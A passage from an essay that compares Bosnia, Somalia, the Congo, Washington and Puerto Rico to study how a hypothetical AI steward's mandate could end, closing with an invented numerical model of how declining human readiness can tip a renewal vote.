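Dependence is probably a secondary cause of the deadlock. Politicians benefit from obstruction mainly because of the constitution and the conflict behind it. The High Representative makes obstruction less risky, because politicians can expect him to prevent the worst results, and he lets moderates get reforms without defending them. That would prolong the deadlock even if he did not create it. Outside governments matter too. HIIA argues that the office's authority always rested on agreement among Western governments, which has now collapsed.

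Bosnia is a weaker precedent for an AI steward than it first appears. Its people have never voted on whether to keep the High Representative, and Bosnian officials do most of the daily work of government, so they could still run the ministries if the office closed. But Bosnia suggests that distrust between groups could lead them to renew a mandate even if they hadn't lost the skills to govern. Suppose an AI steward had spent twenty years dividing river water between two regions that distrust each other. Even if both had excellent engineers, each region could vote to renew the mandate because it feared that the other would control the gates.

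## Somalia and the Congo in 1960, with and without a duty to prepare

Bosnia must meet a list of conditions before the High Representative leaves, so nobody knows when that will happen. In Somalia, the United Nations instead limited Italy's rule to ten years and required Italy to prepare the country for independence in that time. Somalia became independent on 1 July 1960, and its elected government lasted nine years. The Belgian Congo had become independent a day earlier. Belgium had agreed to the date only five months in advance and had put almost no Africans in senior posts. Within two weeks of independence, the Congolese army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened, and the rich mining province of Katanga had declared independence.

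The contrast between Somalia and the Congo is imperfect evidence for a readiness duty, which obliges whoever is in power to make others able to replace them. The Congo was much bigger and had minerals that foreign companies and governments badly wanted, and some of what went wrong there had little to do with training.

### A trusteeship with an end date

Southern Somalia was an Italian colony until Britain captured it in 1941. After the war the victorious powers could not agree what to do with it, so they passed the question to the UN General Assembly, which made the former colony a trust territory, to be governed by a state under UN supervision. Under Article 76 of the UN Charter, one aim of trusteeship is to promote the inhabitants' "progressive development towards self-government or independence", but the article sets no deadline.

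Somalia got a deadline because delegates distrusted Italy. An American proposal would have made the country independent after ten years "unless the General Assembly should subsequently decide otherwise". The Philippines persuaded a committee to delete those words, as Mohamed Trunji recounts in a chapter of Carpanelli and Scovazzi's *Political and legal aspects of Italian colonialism in Somalia* (2020). Trunji adds that delegates settled on ten years because they could agree on it, not because anyone had worked out how long preparation would take. Somalis had also disagreed about the length. According to *Somalia*, a 1982 country study, the main nationalist party, the Somali Youth League, had asked for ten years under an international commission, while a party of farming clans had suggested thirty.

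The final agreement set Italy's authority to expire ten years after the General Assembly approved the text, as the Assembly recalled in *Date of the independence of the Trust Territory of Somaliland* (1959). Anyone who wanted Italy to stay longer would have had to win support for a new arrangement.

The UN also monitored how Italy used the time, and it did not rely on Italy alone for information. Under the United Nations Charter, the Trusteeship Council wrote a questionnaire about political, economic, social and educational progress, which the governing state had to answer in a report every year. The United Nations' *Operation of the Trusteeship System* explains that an official of the governing state presented the report and took questions before the Council voted on its recommendations. Inhabitants could send petitions, and the Council sent missions to the territories. Somalia also had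 its own UN Advisory Council, made up of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines, which sat in Mogadishu and reported separately. At the UN Trusteeship Council's *921st Meeting* (1958), members had before them petitions, the Advisory Council's report, and the report of a mission that had visited East Africa the year before.

These examiners were not wholly independent. The Charter gave the states that governed trust territories half the seats on the UN Trusteeship Council. An Italian diplomat presided over the Council's *1097th meeting* (1960), at which one delegate after another congratulated Italy on its work in Somalia. The Council could only make recommendations, so a governing state could ignore advice it disliked until the ten years ended.

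The deadline may have mattered more than the supervision. The anthropologist I. M. Lewis thought the deadline gave Somalia "a strong sense of urgency", whereas progress was leisurely in neighbouring British Somaliland, which had no date for independence. Somalia elected a legislature in 1956. British Somaliland got a legislative council a year later, and the governor chose its six members. British Somaliland is a fairer comparison than the Congo, since Somalis lived on both sides of the border. But it also had no UN supervision, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the deadline.

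### What Italy handed over

The Italians began the trusteeship with a show of military force, jailed some leaders of the Somali Youth League and removed others from senior jobs they had held under the British. Relations stayed poor for about three years.

Then Italy gave up control in stages. By 1955 every district commissioner, the official who ran a rural district, was Somali. In 1956 the new assembly took over lawmaking on domestic matters and a Somali prime minister formed a government, although the Italian administrator could still veto laws. For the four years before independence, Somalis ran much of the state while the Italians were still there to help or step in.

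At the UN Trusteeship Council's *1014th Meeting* (1959), a year before independence, the Advisory Council's chairman reported that Somalis headed 15 of the 19 government departments, though a Somali minister counted 14. The number of Italians in the civil service had fallen by 83 in a year. Somali officers had commanded the whole police force since December 1958. *Security and State Building in the Experience of the Italian Trust Administration* (2021) reports that the police school in Mogadishu had accepted one applicant in 20 or 30. More than 100 Somalis were at universities abroad, and by 1957 nearly 2,000 were in secondary, technical or university courses.

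These figures show who held the posts but give little evidence of how well they did the work. The Advisory Council's chairman said that Somalis ran their offices "with marked efficiency", but this was a compliment at a diplomatic meeting.

Somali opposition parties gave a very different account at the same meeting. A representative of the Great Somalia League said that Italy was preventing a class of Somali experts from emerging, so that the country would still need Italian ones after independence. The record on district commissioners and police officers is evidence against this as a general charge, but the charge is more plausible for the professions, because the country had too few doctors and no Somalis trained for the highest judgeships.

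The opposition also complained about the general election of March 1959, saying that the authorities had rejected its candidates and arrested its leaders. Most of the opposition boycotted the vote, and the Somali Youth League won 83 of the 90 seats, 61 of them unopposed. The opposition used its right to petition to ask for a new election under international supervision. The request was heard in New York but not granted, and members of the assembly elected in 1959 later sat in the first parliament of the independent state.

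The date changed only once. In August 1959 the assembly rejected, by 51 votes to 12, a motion for independence by the end of that year if possible, but it asked Italy to consider a date earlier than December 1960. The General Assembly agreed to 1 July. Independence could therefore be brought forward if progress was good, but not delayed if it was poor.

A month before independence, Italian officials told the UN Trusteeship Council's *1094th meeting* (1960) how things stood:

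| Function | Position on 31 May 1960 |
|---|---|
| Foreign affairs and defence | Italy would transfer both on independence day |
| Army | About 1,000 men, drawn from the police, with no Italian officers |
| Currency | The assembly had not yet passed the laws for a national bank, so nobody could start printing banknotes |
| Courts | Somalis had filled seven district judgeships in 1959, but Italians still held senior ones |
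| Law | Labour and maritime codes complete, other codes waiting for the constitution |
| Elections | No finished census or electoral register |
| Budget | Expected annual spending of 105 million somalos against revenue of 90 million |

Some of the gaps in the preparations were serious, although Italy's representative called the outstanding points about the transfer of powers "entirely matters of detail". Italy's original plan for the transfer had contained no arrangements for security, and in 1959 the Advisory Council could only suggest relying on the goodwill of people in the region instead. The Somali assembly preferred an army, which the government set up in March 1960, less than four months before independence.

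Somalia became independent without being ready to do everything a state does. Italy promised to cover its budget deficit for the rest of the year and to send experts. A fixed date for independence leaves some work unfinished, and the former ruler can help with that work afterwards if it is willing and the new government wants the help.

### Thirty years or five months

Belgium had accepted the UN Charter's general promise to develop self-government in colonies, but nobody had given it a date by which to do so in the Congo. The Trusteeship Council did not examine its work there either.

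In December 1955 Jef van Bilsen, a Belgian academic, proposed a thirty-year plan for the emancipation of the Congo and neighbouring Ruanda-Urundi. He argued that the Congo had no African doctors, engineers or army officers because Belgium had not trained any, and that training them would take a generation. Many Belgians thought him reckless for naming a date at all. In 1956 one group of educated Congolese welcomed the thirty-year plan, but within weeks ABAKO, an association of the Kongo people that was becoming a political party, rejected it and demanded immediate emancipation.

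Riots broke out in the capital, Léopoldville, in January 1959. A year later, Belgium met Congolese leaders in Brussels and agreed that the Congo would become independent on 30 June 1960, less than five years after Van Bilsen proposed his thirty-year plan. Just before the handover, Colin Legum surveyed the forecasts in *The Belgian Congo (II) Towards Independence* and wrote, "Nobody is optimistic."

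Herbert Weiss argues in *Congo's independence struggle viewed fifty years later* that the common summary of the Congo's lack of preparation, that it had only sixteen university graduates, gives a false impression. The figure is roughly right for secular universities, but about 3,000 Congolese had attended Catholic seminaries, where the teaching was rigorous and included Latin and Greek, and more than 500 were priests. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, the Congo had the sixth-highest primary enrolment rate in Africa, but Belgium cared more about keeping order than about training an elite.

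The figures for senior posts are more informative. In 1959 Congolese held three of the 4,875 posts in the top three grades of the civil service, according to the website Global Black History. A seminary could teach someone to think and write well, but it gave him no experience of running a province or a customs service. Somalia also had few graduates, but its advantage was that Somalis had been running districts for five years.

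Belgium expected to make up for this by staying. Under the agreements of 1960 it would keep its civil servants and two military bases in the Congo, as a booklet from Belgium's AfricaMuseum explains. Congolese ministers would give orders to a mostly Belgian administration. The plan for independence therefore depended on thousands of Belgians staying in their jobs.

### What went wrong in July

The trouble started in the army, the Force Publique. From 1900 until independence, no African could rise above sergeant-major (Leloup, 2015). Soldiers had watched Congolese politicians become ministers while their own ranks and Belgian officers stayed the same. On 5 July the Belgian commander, General Émile Janssens, told them that nothing would change, and is said to have written on a blackboard that "after independence" equalled "before independence". Troops mutinied that day. As the mutiny spread,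 soldiers attacked Europeans, and Belgian officials fled in large numbers.

Belgium began sending troops on 9 July, officially to protect its citizens. The Congolese government hadn't asked for them, so Belgium was breaking the friendship treaty the two countries had just made, according to Omniatlas' *Sub-Saharan Africa 1960*. On 11 July Moïse Tshombe declared Katanga independent, with the support of Belgian troops and businesses. Two days later Belgian paratroopers seized the airport in Léopoldville. The Congolese government had lost control of its army, its richest province and parts of its capital in just over a week.

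Lack of preparation explains some of this. If Belgium had begun training African officers ten years earlier, the soldiers would have had less to resent, and a Congolese general might have handled them better than Janssens did. But the soldiers mutinied because they were angry that independence had changed so little for them, not because they had too little education to serve in the army of an independent state. A longer transition under the same officers could have made them angrier.

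The Belgian government decided to intervene, and a better-trained civil service could have prevented that only by preventing the mutiny that gave Belgium its reason. Lack of training explains Katanga's secession even less. The province had copper, a regional party that resented sharing the proceeds, and a foreign army on its side, so even an experienced national government could have lost it.

The lack of preparation did the most harm after the Belgian officials fled, because hardly any Congolese had experience of their jobs. Other countries have kept their post offices and hospitals running through mutinies and secessions, but in the Congo the UN had to send civilian experts as well as soldiers. The shortage of experienced officials made the crisis much harder to contain, though it didn't cause most of it.

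### Somalia after the handover

Somalia also had an army revolt. The former British Somaliland had joined the new state on 1 July 1960 with different laws, taxes and official languages, and many northerners felt they had lost out. In December 1961, British-trained junior officers in the north rebelled against serving under southerners, but their own sergeants and corporals arrested them.

For some years the political system worked fairly well. Newspapers, parties and nomads with radios argued about politics. In 1967 parliament voted to replace President Aden Abdullah Osman with a former prime minister, Abdirashid Ali Shermarke, and Osman stepped down. The district offices and police that Somalis had taken over in the 1950s did not collapse.

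The new state's leaders also wanted to unite with the Somalis of Ethiopia, Kenya and French Somaliland. They built up the army to make this claim credible, and from 1962 the Soviet Union lent the money to equip it and trained more than 800 of its men. A border war with Ethiopia in early 1964 lasted about two months and did not settle the dispute.

Sixty-four parties competed in the election of March 1969. Most winners from small parties promptly joined the Somali Youth League, which soon held, with one coalition partner, 120 of the 123 seats. Losers complained of rigging, sometimes with good evidence. The Supreme Court refused to hear their petitions, although it had accepted such cases before. The chief of police had resigned just before the vote, after refusing to let police vehicles carry the ruling party's supporters to the polls. On 15 October one of Shermarke's bodyguards killed him,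 and six days later the army seized power. Its commander, Mohamed Siad Barre, headed a military council that banned parties, abolished parliament and suspended the constitution.

It would be unfair to blame all this on the trusteeship. Nine years had passed since it ended, and the Cold War and Somalia's claims to territory in Ethiopia and Kenya had done a lot to enlarge the army. Preparing administrators evidently doesn't prevent military coups, since Ghana and Nigeria, which started with far more graduates and experienced officials, both had them in 1966.

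Still, two of the weaknesses were visible before the Italians left. The plan for the transfer had ignored the army, and the 1959 election had convinced the opposition that it would get neither a fair contest nor a fair hearing if it lost. Italy had taught Somalis to run departments, which is easier than fixing either weakness and much easier to measure. A readiness test for life after an AI steward could make the same mistake if it checked that every ministry had trained staff but not who would settle a disputed election.

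### Resolution 1514 and the pretext argument

On 14 December 1960, with the Congo still in crisis, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1514, a declaration on ending colonial rule. According to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1514*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev first raised the subject, 43 African and Asian countries sponsored the resolution, and it passed by 89 votes to none with nine abstentions. In the third paragraph, the Assembly declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

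The sponsors had to answer some colonial powers' long-held view that independence should depend on a territory's reaching a certain economic, social and educational level. That autumn, Iran's delegate told a UN General Assembly committee that his country had never accepted this condition.

The case against a test of readiness for self-government starts with the colonial government's control over it. That government decides how many secondary schools to build and whom to promote, then judges whether the people it has or hasn't trained can govern. If it finds them unready, it stays and keeps the jobs, the mines and the military bases. The less it has done to prepare people, the stronger its grounds for staying. Officials may make this judgment sincerely, since someone who has never worked under an African superior may doubt that Africans can govern.

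The Congo fits this argument almost perfectly. Belgium barred Africans from becoming officers for sixty years, and the lack of African officers then became a reason to delay independence another thirty years. Van Bilsen saw that Belgium was at fault, but his plan still left Belgium in charge of the remedy. More time would have helped only if Belgium had used it differently, and before 1955 it had shown little sign of wanting to.

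Nobody had said what level of literacy or how many doctors would be enough for independence, and plenty of independent states would have failed any demanding test. Some of the necessary skills, such as keeping a coalition together, are hard to learn without holding power.

Preparation still matters, and the sponsors of the declaration didn't claim otherwise. In another resolution from the same session, the UN General Assembly repeated that poor preparation must not delay independence and, in the next paragraph, urged colonial powers to do more for education and economic development. A ruler could owe people both training and a departure date, and would still have to leave on that date if it failed to provide the training.

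### The cost of a failed handover

An absolute rule against delaying independence can punish the people it is meant to protect, because people die when a state collapses. Estimates of the deaths in the Congo crisis, which lasted until 1965, often run to about 100,000. The dead were overwhelmingly Congolese, while most of the people responsible for the lack of preparation went home to Belgium. Such a rule may also suit a negligent ruler, who can leave without preparing the country and claim to be respecting self-determination.

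The word "pretext" leaves room for some delays. If the new government itself had asked for a six-month postponement to finish training air traffic controllers, that would hardly be a pretext. But the sponsors probably meant something stricter, since the declaration also calls for a "speedy and unconditional end" to colonialism, and any exception for honest delays would require someone to judge which delays were honest.

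The Congo is also weaker evidence for delay than it first appears. Much of the violence came from the mutiny, the intervention and the secession, and more years of Belgian rule might have fixed none of their causes. A fair comparison also includes the deaths caused by refusing to hand over power. The Léopoldville riots of 1959 had already killed at least dozens of people, and a government that tried to hold on until 1985 would probably have faced a war.

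So the reply shows that a ruler shouldn't leave without preparation, but not that the ruler should decide when preparation is complete. That matters for an AI steward, which might both train the officials meant to replace it and report on whether they were ready. In Somalia, elected Somalis helped make the final decision about timing. They turned down independence by the end of 1959 and asked for it some months later, knowing that if they and Italy disagreed, Italy would still have to leave in December 1960.

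## Financial control boards in Washington and Puerto Rico

The US Congress has twice created a temporary financial control board and let the board decide when the local government could do without it. It put one over the finances of Washington, D.C., in 1995 and created another for Puerto Rico in 2016. Neither board had a closing date. Each would stay until it certified that the local government could borrow at reasonable rates and had balanced its budget four years in a row. Washington's board closed in 2001, while Puerto Rico's is in its eleventh year.

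These conditions are much more precise than Bosnia's 5+2 agenda, and an accountant can check most of them. If clear exit conditions were enough to end a temporary authority, both boards should be gone by now.

### How Washington lost and regained its agencies

In early 1995 Washington was close to running out of cash, and rating agencies had cut its bonds to junk. That April Congress passed the *District of Columbia Financial Responsibility and Management Assistance Act of 1995* to eliminate the city's deficits and "management inefficiencies", and the president appointed a five-member board. Congress also restricted the city's borrowing, sent the city's annual federal payment to the board, and let the board issue bonds. A new chief financial officer (CFO) took over the mayor's financial duties while the board was in control. The CFO collected taxes, paid bills, approved contracts and kept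 agencies within their budgets.

The board soon went beyond finance. It took control of the public schools in November 1996, and in August 1997 Congress gave it power over nine city agencies, including public works, housing and human services. The board hired a chief management officer to run these agencies, a post that Congress later wrote into the Act. Marion Barry was still the elected mayor, but he no longer ran most of the city's government.

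In November 1998, voters elected Anthony Williams, who had been Washington's CFO under the board, as mayor. When he took office in January 1999, the board gave him day-to-day control of the city's agencies, more than two years before it closed. As in Somalia, local leaders got some practice at governing while the outside authority could still step in. Williams had also learned the city's finances while working under the board.

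### What stayed behind in Washington

By 1998 Washington was on course to leave the board's control. The city and the board had agreed on a 1999 budget of $5.2 billion with a surplus of $41 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY1999*. That would be the city's third annual surplus in a row, and a fourth followed in 2000. The board was still approving the city's budget in spring 2001, according to the Service's *District of Columbia Appropriations Act for FY2002*, and closed that September.

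Washington balanced its four budgets partly through better management, but also because the federal government had taken over its largest pension debts and responsibility for its prisons in 1997, and because the economy was booming. Those budgets don't show how the city would have coped with its old obligations, or in a recession.

Washington didn't fully return to its old system of government, because Congress kept the chief financial officer (CFO) and later made the office's independence permanent. The CFO serves a five-year term and makes the revenue forecast that limits what the city can spend. The mayor can dismiss the CFO only for cause and with the approval of two-thirds of the council. Elected politicians can again choose what to spend money on, but they can't decide for themselves how much is available.

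The board can also return. The D.C. Code's *Control periods described* lists seven events that start a new control period, including a default, a missed payroll, a missed pension payment and a large enough cash deficit. None of them brought the board back in the two decades after it closed. This may be because the city had learned to manage its money or because its politicians feared losing power again, and we can't tell which from the city's good record. Either way, the chance of a return made closing the board less risky. Voters might be less afraid to let an AI steward's mandate lapse if they knew they could recall it in an emergency, although politicians might then prepare less carefully.

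### Emergency surgery in Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico had just over $70 billion of public debt in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico's Public Debts* (2022). That was nearly four times what Detroit owed when it went bankrupt. Congress had excluded Puerto Rico's public bodies from the usual bankruptcy process in 1984. In June 2016, the Puerto Rico Oversight, Management, and Economic Stability Act (PROMESA) gave them a similar process, but only a new Financial Oversight and Management Board (FOMB) could start it on their behalf.

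Puerto Rico's board has seven seats, and the president fills most of them from lists that congressional leaders supply. It approves the island's budget and can write its own if the elected government's version doesn't meet the law's requirements. It can also stop the government from applying a law that conflicts with its financial plan.

David Skeel, a law professor and one of the first members of Puerto Rico's board, told Archer (2026), in *PROMESA Turns 10*, that he had thought of the members as emergency surgeons. They expected the work to take their three-year terms and perhaps another year. They found about six accounting systems, two weeks' cash, and a governor who did not know how much revenue he had. Hurricane Maria then devastated the island in 2017, and earthquakes and the pandemic followed.

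Section 209 of PROMESA, which appears in the U.S. Code, sets an exit test much like Washington's:

| | Washington | Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Adequate access to short-term and long-term credit at reasonable rates | The same |
| Budgets | Four consecutive years without spending more than revenue | The same, with budgets that follow modified accrual accounting |
| Who certifies | The board, after consulting the city's inspector general | The board |

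Modified accrual accounting counts most spending when the government takes on the obligation, even if it pays later. Suppose a government owes hospitals $200 million in June but doesn't pay until July, when the new financial year starts. The old year's budget may balance on a cash basis, but under modified accrual it has to include the $200 million.

### How close Puerto Rico is to passing

By the end of 2026, Puerto Rico had met neither condition. In a July 2025 briefing for Republican members of a House subcommittee, congressional staff wrote that the budget passed the month before was the first of the four required (Degenfelder and Hulehan, *Puerto Rico's Fiscal Recovery Under PROMESA and the Road Ahead*, 2025). In June 2026 the board approved a second budget that it had agreed with the governor and legislature. Slavin described it as balanced under modified accrual standards (*San Juan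 plans to borrow $356 million*, 2026).

The board is more cautious. FOMB's *Oversight Board Certifies Fiscal Year 2027 Commonwealth Budget* (2026) reports that the board is still evaluating whether either budget meets those standards, and that every budget it has certified has balanced on a cash basis. Whether Puerto Rico has had a decade of balanced budgets or has yet to complete one year that counts therefore depends on the accounting rule.

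Even if both budgets pass, the fourth year won't end until June 2029, and the results will then have to be checked. Caro González (2026), in *Last minute budget changes wouldn't derail the Fiscal Oversight Board's exit*, reported that the board still considered the first budget balanced but would have to wait for audited accounts. In June 2026 the latest completed accounts were for 2022, and the 2023 accounts were still unfinished three years after that year ended. With the same delay, nobody could check the 2029 figures until after mid-2032.

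The borrowing condition depends heavily on the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), the last big public body still restructuring its debt. FOMB maintains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that Puerto Rico can regain adequate access to credit only after restructuring all its debt. The board has offered PREPA's creditors about $2.6 billion. In 2024, an appeals court decided that bondholders had a claim on the utility's net revenue, which raised the amount they could claim from $2.4 billion to $8.5 billion. The two sides have been deadlocked since.

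Running the electricity system has become another legal problem. In *PR Supreme Court decision on LUMA* (2026), published on 25 November, FOMB announced that it was reviewing a ruling by Puerto Rico's highest court that voided an extension of PREPA's contract with LUMA, the private company that operates the grid.

### The price of the board

Puerto Rico's board has been expensive, though probably less so than the usual comparison suggests. The Government of Puerto Rico's *Ten Years of Board Expenditures* puts the board's own operating costs at about $498 million over nine financial years, based mostly on budgeted rather than actual figures. It adds $1.477 billion for lawyers, consultants and other professionals in the court cases, and compares the total of $1.98 billion with an official forecast of $370 million.

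According to one of its slides, the two amounts overlap and should not simply be added. The forecast also covered only the board, over ten years, so it is fairer to compare it with the $498 million, which is about a third higher after only nine years.

The restructurings have cut $63 billion of debt and other claims to $28.1 billion, so even a $2 billion bill is small beside the reduction. But Puerto Rico might have got the same result for less, since the board and the elected government each hired lawyers and financial advisers for the same cases. The federal court and others raised concerns about the duplication.

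### Trump tries to remove the members

On 1 August 2025, President Trump sent dismissal notices to five board members, and to a sixth later that month. PROMESA allows a president to remove members only "for cause", but the notices stated no cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempted Dismissals of Members of Puerto Rico's Financial Oversight and Management Board* (2026), three of the six sued. The White House then sent letters accusing members of inefficiency and neglect, but in October a federal judge ruled that the letters came too late and blocked the three removals.

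The case returned to the same judge in August 2026, after the Supreme Court decided another removal dispute. The government accepted a permanent injunction against the 2025 dismissals, but not against future dismissals that follow the law, according to The San Juan Daily Star's *US DOJ tells court it does not oppose permanent injunction*. El Nuevo Día's *A federal judge in San Juan orders the continuation of the injunction* (2026) reports that the judge made the injunction permanent on 1 September. Trump had still not filled the seats of the three members who left without suing, according to Delgado's *Donald Trump leaves three financial Oversight Board seats vacant* (2026).

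These dismissals were an attempt to control the board rather than close it. Puerto Ricans had reason to care because new members could have offered PREPA's bondholders a more generous deal at the expense of electricity customers. A journalist told Connecticut Public (2025) that many feared this and that "we don't see an end" to the board. The dispute may also have delayed a settlement. One observer quoted in Slavin's *Trump still looking to remove Puerto Rico Oversight Board members* (2026) thought the government's latest filing would encourage bondholders to hold out for more.

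An AI steward's mandate could have the same weakness. If a small panel decides when people are ready to govern, anyone who wants the steward to stay, or wants to influence it, has a strong reason to capture the panel.

### Why only one board has closed

The size of the debt explains much of the difference between the two cases. Washington needed cash and tighter control of its spending, but it never went bankrupt. Puerto Rico had to negotiate with many groups of creditors, and in 2022 it still owed $57 billion in pensions and other retirement benefits, equal to 73% of its gross national product. The federal government permanently relieved Washington of its pension debts. Puerto Rico instead got about $60 billion in disaster relief, which helped it settle with creditors but is now running out.

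Washington's board also judged its own exit and then left, so self-certification can't be the whole explanation. The evidence each board needed matters more. Washington's test relied on accounts that the city published every year, while Puerto Rico's relies on accounts that are years late and, as the board interprets it, a deal that bondholders can refuse. The bankruptcy scholar Alvin Velázquez told Archer that Congress should have set a fixed term, with an end that isn't "at the discretion of third parties".

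It is less clear that the board stays because it benefits from staying. Its members work without pay, but its staff and advisers would lose work if it left. Outside professional and legal services accounted for $43 million of its $59.8 million budget in 2025. There is no proof that these interests have delayed its exit, and *El despido de los miembros de la Junta Fiscal fue una decisión* (González, 2026) reports that Skeel, its former chair, has called for it to start preparing to leave.

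Local politicians may benefit too. Velázquez argues that closing the board would stop them from using it as an excuse for doing nothing. In 2024, for example, the board objected to a law that set a new base salary for school cafeteria workers without identifying a funding source. Legislators could take credit for the raise and let the board take the blame for stopping it, though this doesn't show that they passed the law for that reason. Bosnia's party leaders faced much the same temptation to shift blame.

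Washington and Puerto Rico differ most clearly in financial skill. Washington built a strong CFO's office in its first few years under the board, and the city kept it. Puerto Rico has made some progress, including a limit on debt payments and a legislative budget office that estimates what bills would cost. Skeel considers the accounting system largely reformed. But Michelle Sager of the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, described continuing problems in her testimony to Congress, *Puerto Rico* (2025). Puerto Rico's government began installing a single financial system in 2022 and has fallen behind schedule. In the 2024 financial year, legislators enacted 180 laws without an estimate from their new budget office and 11 with one. Officials told Sager's agency that legislators commonly passed bills despite the budget office's warnings.

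The board's spending may be part of the problem because it bought so much expertise from outside firms, and consultants who leave when the court cases end take their knowledge with them. Australia could hire its contractors into the public service, but Puerto Rico would have to compete for them with law firms and consultancies on the mainland.

### Passing the test and being able to govern

Some critics object to the test itself, because a balanced budget shows that a government is solvent but not that it can govern. A government could balance its books by closing clinics or dismissing the accountants it needs to keep them balanced. *PROMESA Has Failed* (2021), a report by the advocacy group Center for Popular Democracy, accuses the unelected board of imposing "devastating austerity measures" that hold back the economy and make another debt crisis likely. No such crisis has occurred so far,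 but the disaster money makes the prediction hard to judge.

People who view the board more favorably see a similar gap. According to Slavin's *PROMESA at 10* (2026), many observers believe that Puerto Rico's debt and budgets have improved but its political culture and economic prospects have not. Degenfelder and Hulehan say PROMESA succeeded in reducing debt, but they found that attempts to reform the civil service, procurement and energy brought little improvement. These shortcomings would not prevent the board from certifying that its work was done.

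Another problem is that the government takes the test while the board is still helping it. FOMB's *Annual Reports* claim that the deficit has been zero since the board began work and that the board prevented nearly $30 billion of unaffordable spending. If so, the balanced budgets are partly the board's achievement and are weak evidence of what legislators would do without it. Likewise, ten years without a flood under an AI steward would not show that human officials could prevent one.

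Robert Mujica, the board's executive director, seems to recognise this. He wants the government to take full ownership of the budget "without continued reliance on the Oversight Board", and FOMB's *Newsletter No. 03 2026* (2026) describes a "co-leadership model" meant to return the main responsibility to elected officials. The model had mixed results in its first full year. The governor and legislature agreed on the original budget for 2026 but not on its final revision, so the board wrote the revision itself, as FOMB's *Oversight Board Certifies Amended Budget For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) explains. The failure was small, since the dispute was about how to use extra revenue, but it was also painless because the board helped.

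Washington's record after 2001 is better evidence that the city could manage its own finances than its four qualifying years under the board, because after 2001 its elected leaders wrote budgets without the board's approval. That evidence wasn't available in advance, so Congress had to take some risk. It limited the possible damage by keeping the CFO and the board's power to return.

The risk was modest because each board took over only part of a government. In both places, judges, police officers and most civil servants kept working, and elected politicians kept writing laws. Both governments could hire accountants from elsewhere in the United States, and Congress could send money or change the rules if an exit went wrong. If an AI steward had run the courts, hospitals and rivers as well as the budget, people would have to take over all of them at once when its mandate ended, perhaps with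 no higher government to help them.

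## What the cases share, and how dependence can change a renewal vote

In each case, people relied on a machine, a contractor or an outside authority for work they might otherwise have done themselves. Some managed well once the help was gone, and others still depend on it.

| Case | What others did for them | Was the loss visible? | Did expertise survive elsewhere? | What ended or prolonged the arrangement | Recovery |
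|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish accountants | Accounting for fixed assets | Not until the software had gone | Yes, at the vendor and on courses | Managers dropped the software without knowing how much staff relied on it | About two years |
| Colonoscopy doctors | Pointing out possible growths | Only to researchers who measured it | Yes | Clinics switched the AI off | No clear lasting loss in Norway |
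| Airline pilots | Most routine flying | Partly, in simulators | Yes | Airlines still use the automation | Unknown |
| Australian public service | IT, project management and other core work | Barely, until an audit in 2023 | Yes, among contractors | The government set targets for cutting it, then dropped them | Partial |
| Bosnia | Unpopular political decisions | Yes | Yes, Bosnian officials kept most skills | Opponents can block the exit conditions | None yet |
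| Somalia | Governing, until Italy handed over in stages | Yes, in yearly UN reviews | Yes, in Italy and at the UN | A fixed date | Nine years of elected government, then a coup |
| Belgian Congo | Nearly all senior posts | Yes, but Belgium did little about it | Mostly among Belgians, who fled | Belgium agreed to leave at five months' notice | The government lost control within two weeks |
| Washington | Budgets, then nine agencies | Yes, in yearly accounts | Yes, across the United States | The board certified that the city had passed its test | Good, though politicians no longer control the revenue forecast |
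| Puerto Rico | The final say over budgets and debt | Partly, because accounts are years late | Yes, at a high price | The government has not passed the test | Incomplete |

Surviving expertise best explains who recovered. The Finnish firm, the Australian government and Washington all rebuilt an ability with help from people elsewhere who still had it. Puerto Rico, the exception, has paid for outside expertise for ten years and its accounts are still late, so it probably matters whether the experts join the staff or at least teach them. None of the cases shows anyone relearning a function that nobody else could still perform.

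Whether people could see the loss mattered less than one might expect. Bosnians have argued about the High Representative for decades without closing the office. At the Finnish firm nobody saw the loss, which made it easier for the managers to drop the software. Precautions on paper are also a poor guide to whether people can manage without the system. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how firms should prepare to lose an AI system, calls a manual fallback "fictional" if the firm has let the manual process deteriorate. The Finnish firm's key user and voluntary courses were that kind of fallback.

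The arrangements in Finland and Washington lasted ten years or less and ended fairly well, while Bosnia's has lasted thirty years and has not ended. This fits the idea that dependence builds up over time. But difficult cases also take longer to end, so the same pattern could appear even if dependence did not grow over time.

The cases we hear about may also be unrepresentative. Frimpong discusses a hiring tool that Amazon dropped after finding that it penalised women. Journalists reported the bias in detail, but no independent account shows how the tool had affected recruiters' judgement by the time Amazon abandoned it. Most withdrawals may go smoothly, or many may go badly without anyone investigating them.

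The biggest difference from a renewal vote is that none of these people voted on whether to keep the arrangement. Managers ended it in Finland, the UN set the end date in Somalia, and Congress wrote the test for ending it in Washington. The Finnish managers could impose two unpleasant years on their staff, but voters who let a steward's mandate lapse would have to go through a similar period themselves.

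### A model of the vote

A small model can show how a loss of readiness might turn into a majority for renewal. All its numbers are invented.

Let R be people's readiness to govern, where 1 means they could take over all the steward's functions without harm and 0 means they could take over none. R starts at 1 and falls by 8% a year, so after t years it is 0.92^t.

Voters in the model value a year of self-government at 6 units more than a year under the steward. They look one ten-year term ahead, so letting the mandate lapse is worth 60 units to them. They weigh this against the transition cost of 100 × (1 − R).

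At the first vote, in year 10, R is 0.43 and the transition cost is 57. A lapse is worth 60, which exceeds the cost by 3 units, so voters choose it. But they would renew if they overestimated the cost by more than about 6%, perhaps because a neighbouring country had just had a bad flood.

Suppose they do. By year 20, R is 0.19 and the cost is 81. Renewal now wins by 21 units, even if no voter misjudges anything. Voters still value self-government as much as they did before the steward arrived, and they would all choose it if the changeover had no cost. Someone who saw only the two results might conclude that the public had grown fond of the steward.

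The break-even point comes when R reaches 0.4, just before the end of year 11, so the first vote was almost the last at which these voters would have chosen to leave.

If practice adds 0.04 to R every year, R is 0.59 at year 20, the cost is 41, and a lapse is again worthwhile. In the long run R settles at 0.5, where the yearly loss of 8% cancels the gain, so the cost never rises above 50. A gain of 0.032 a year would be just enough to keep a lapse worthwhile at every future vote.

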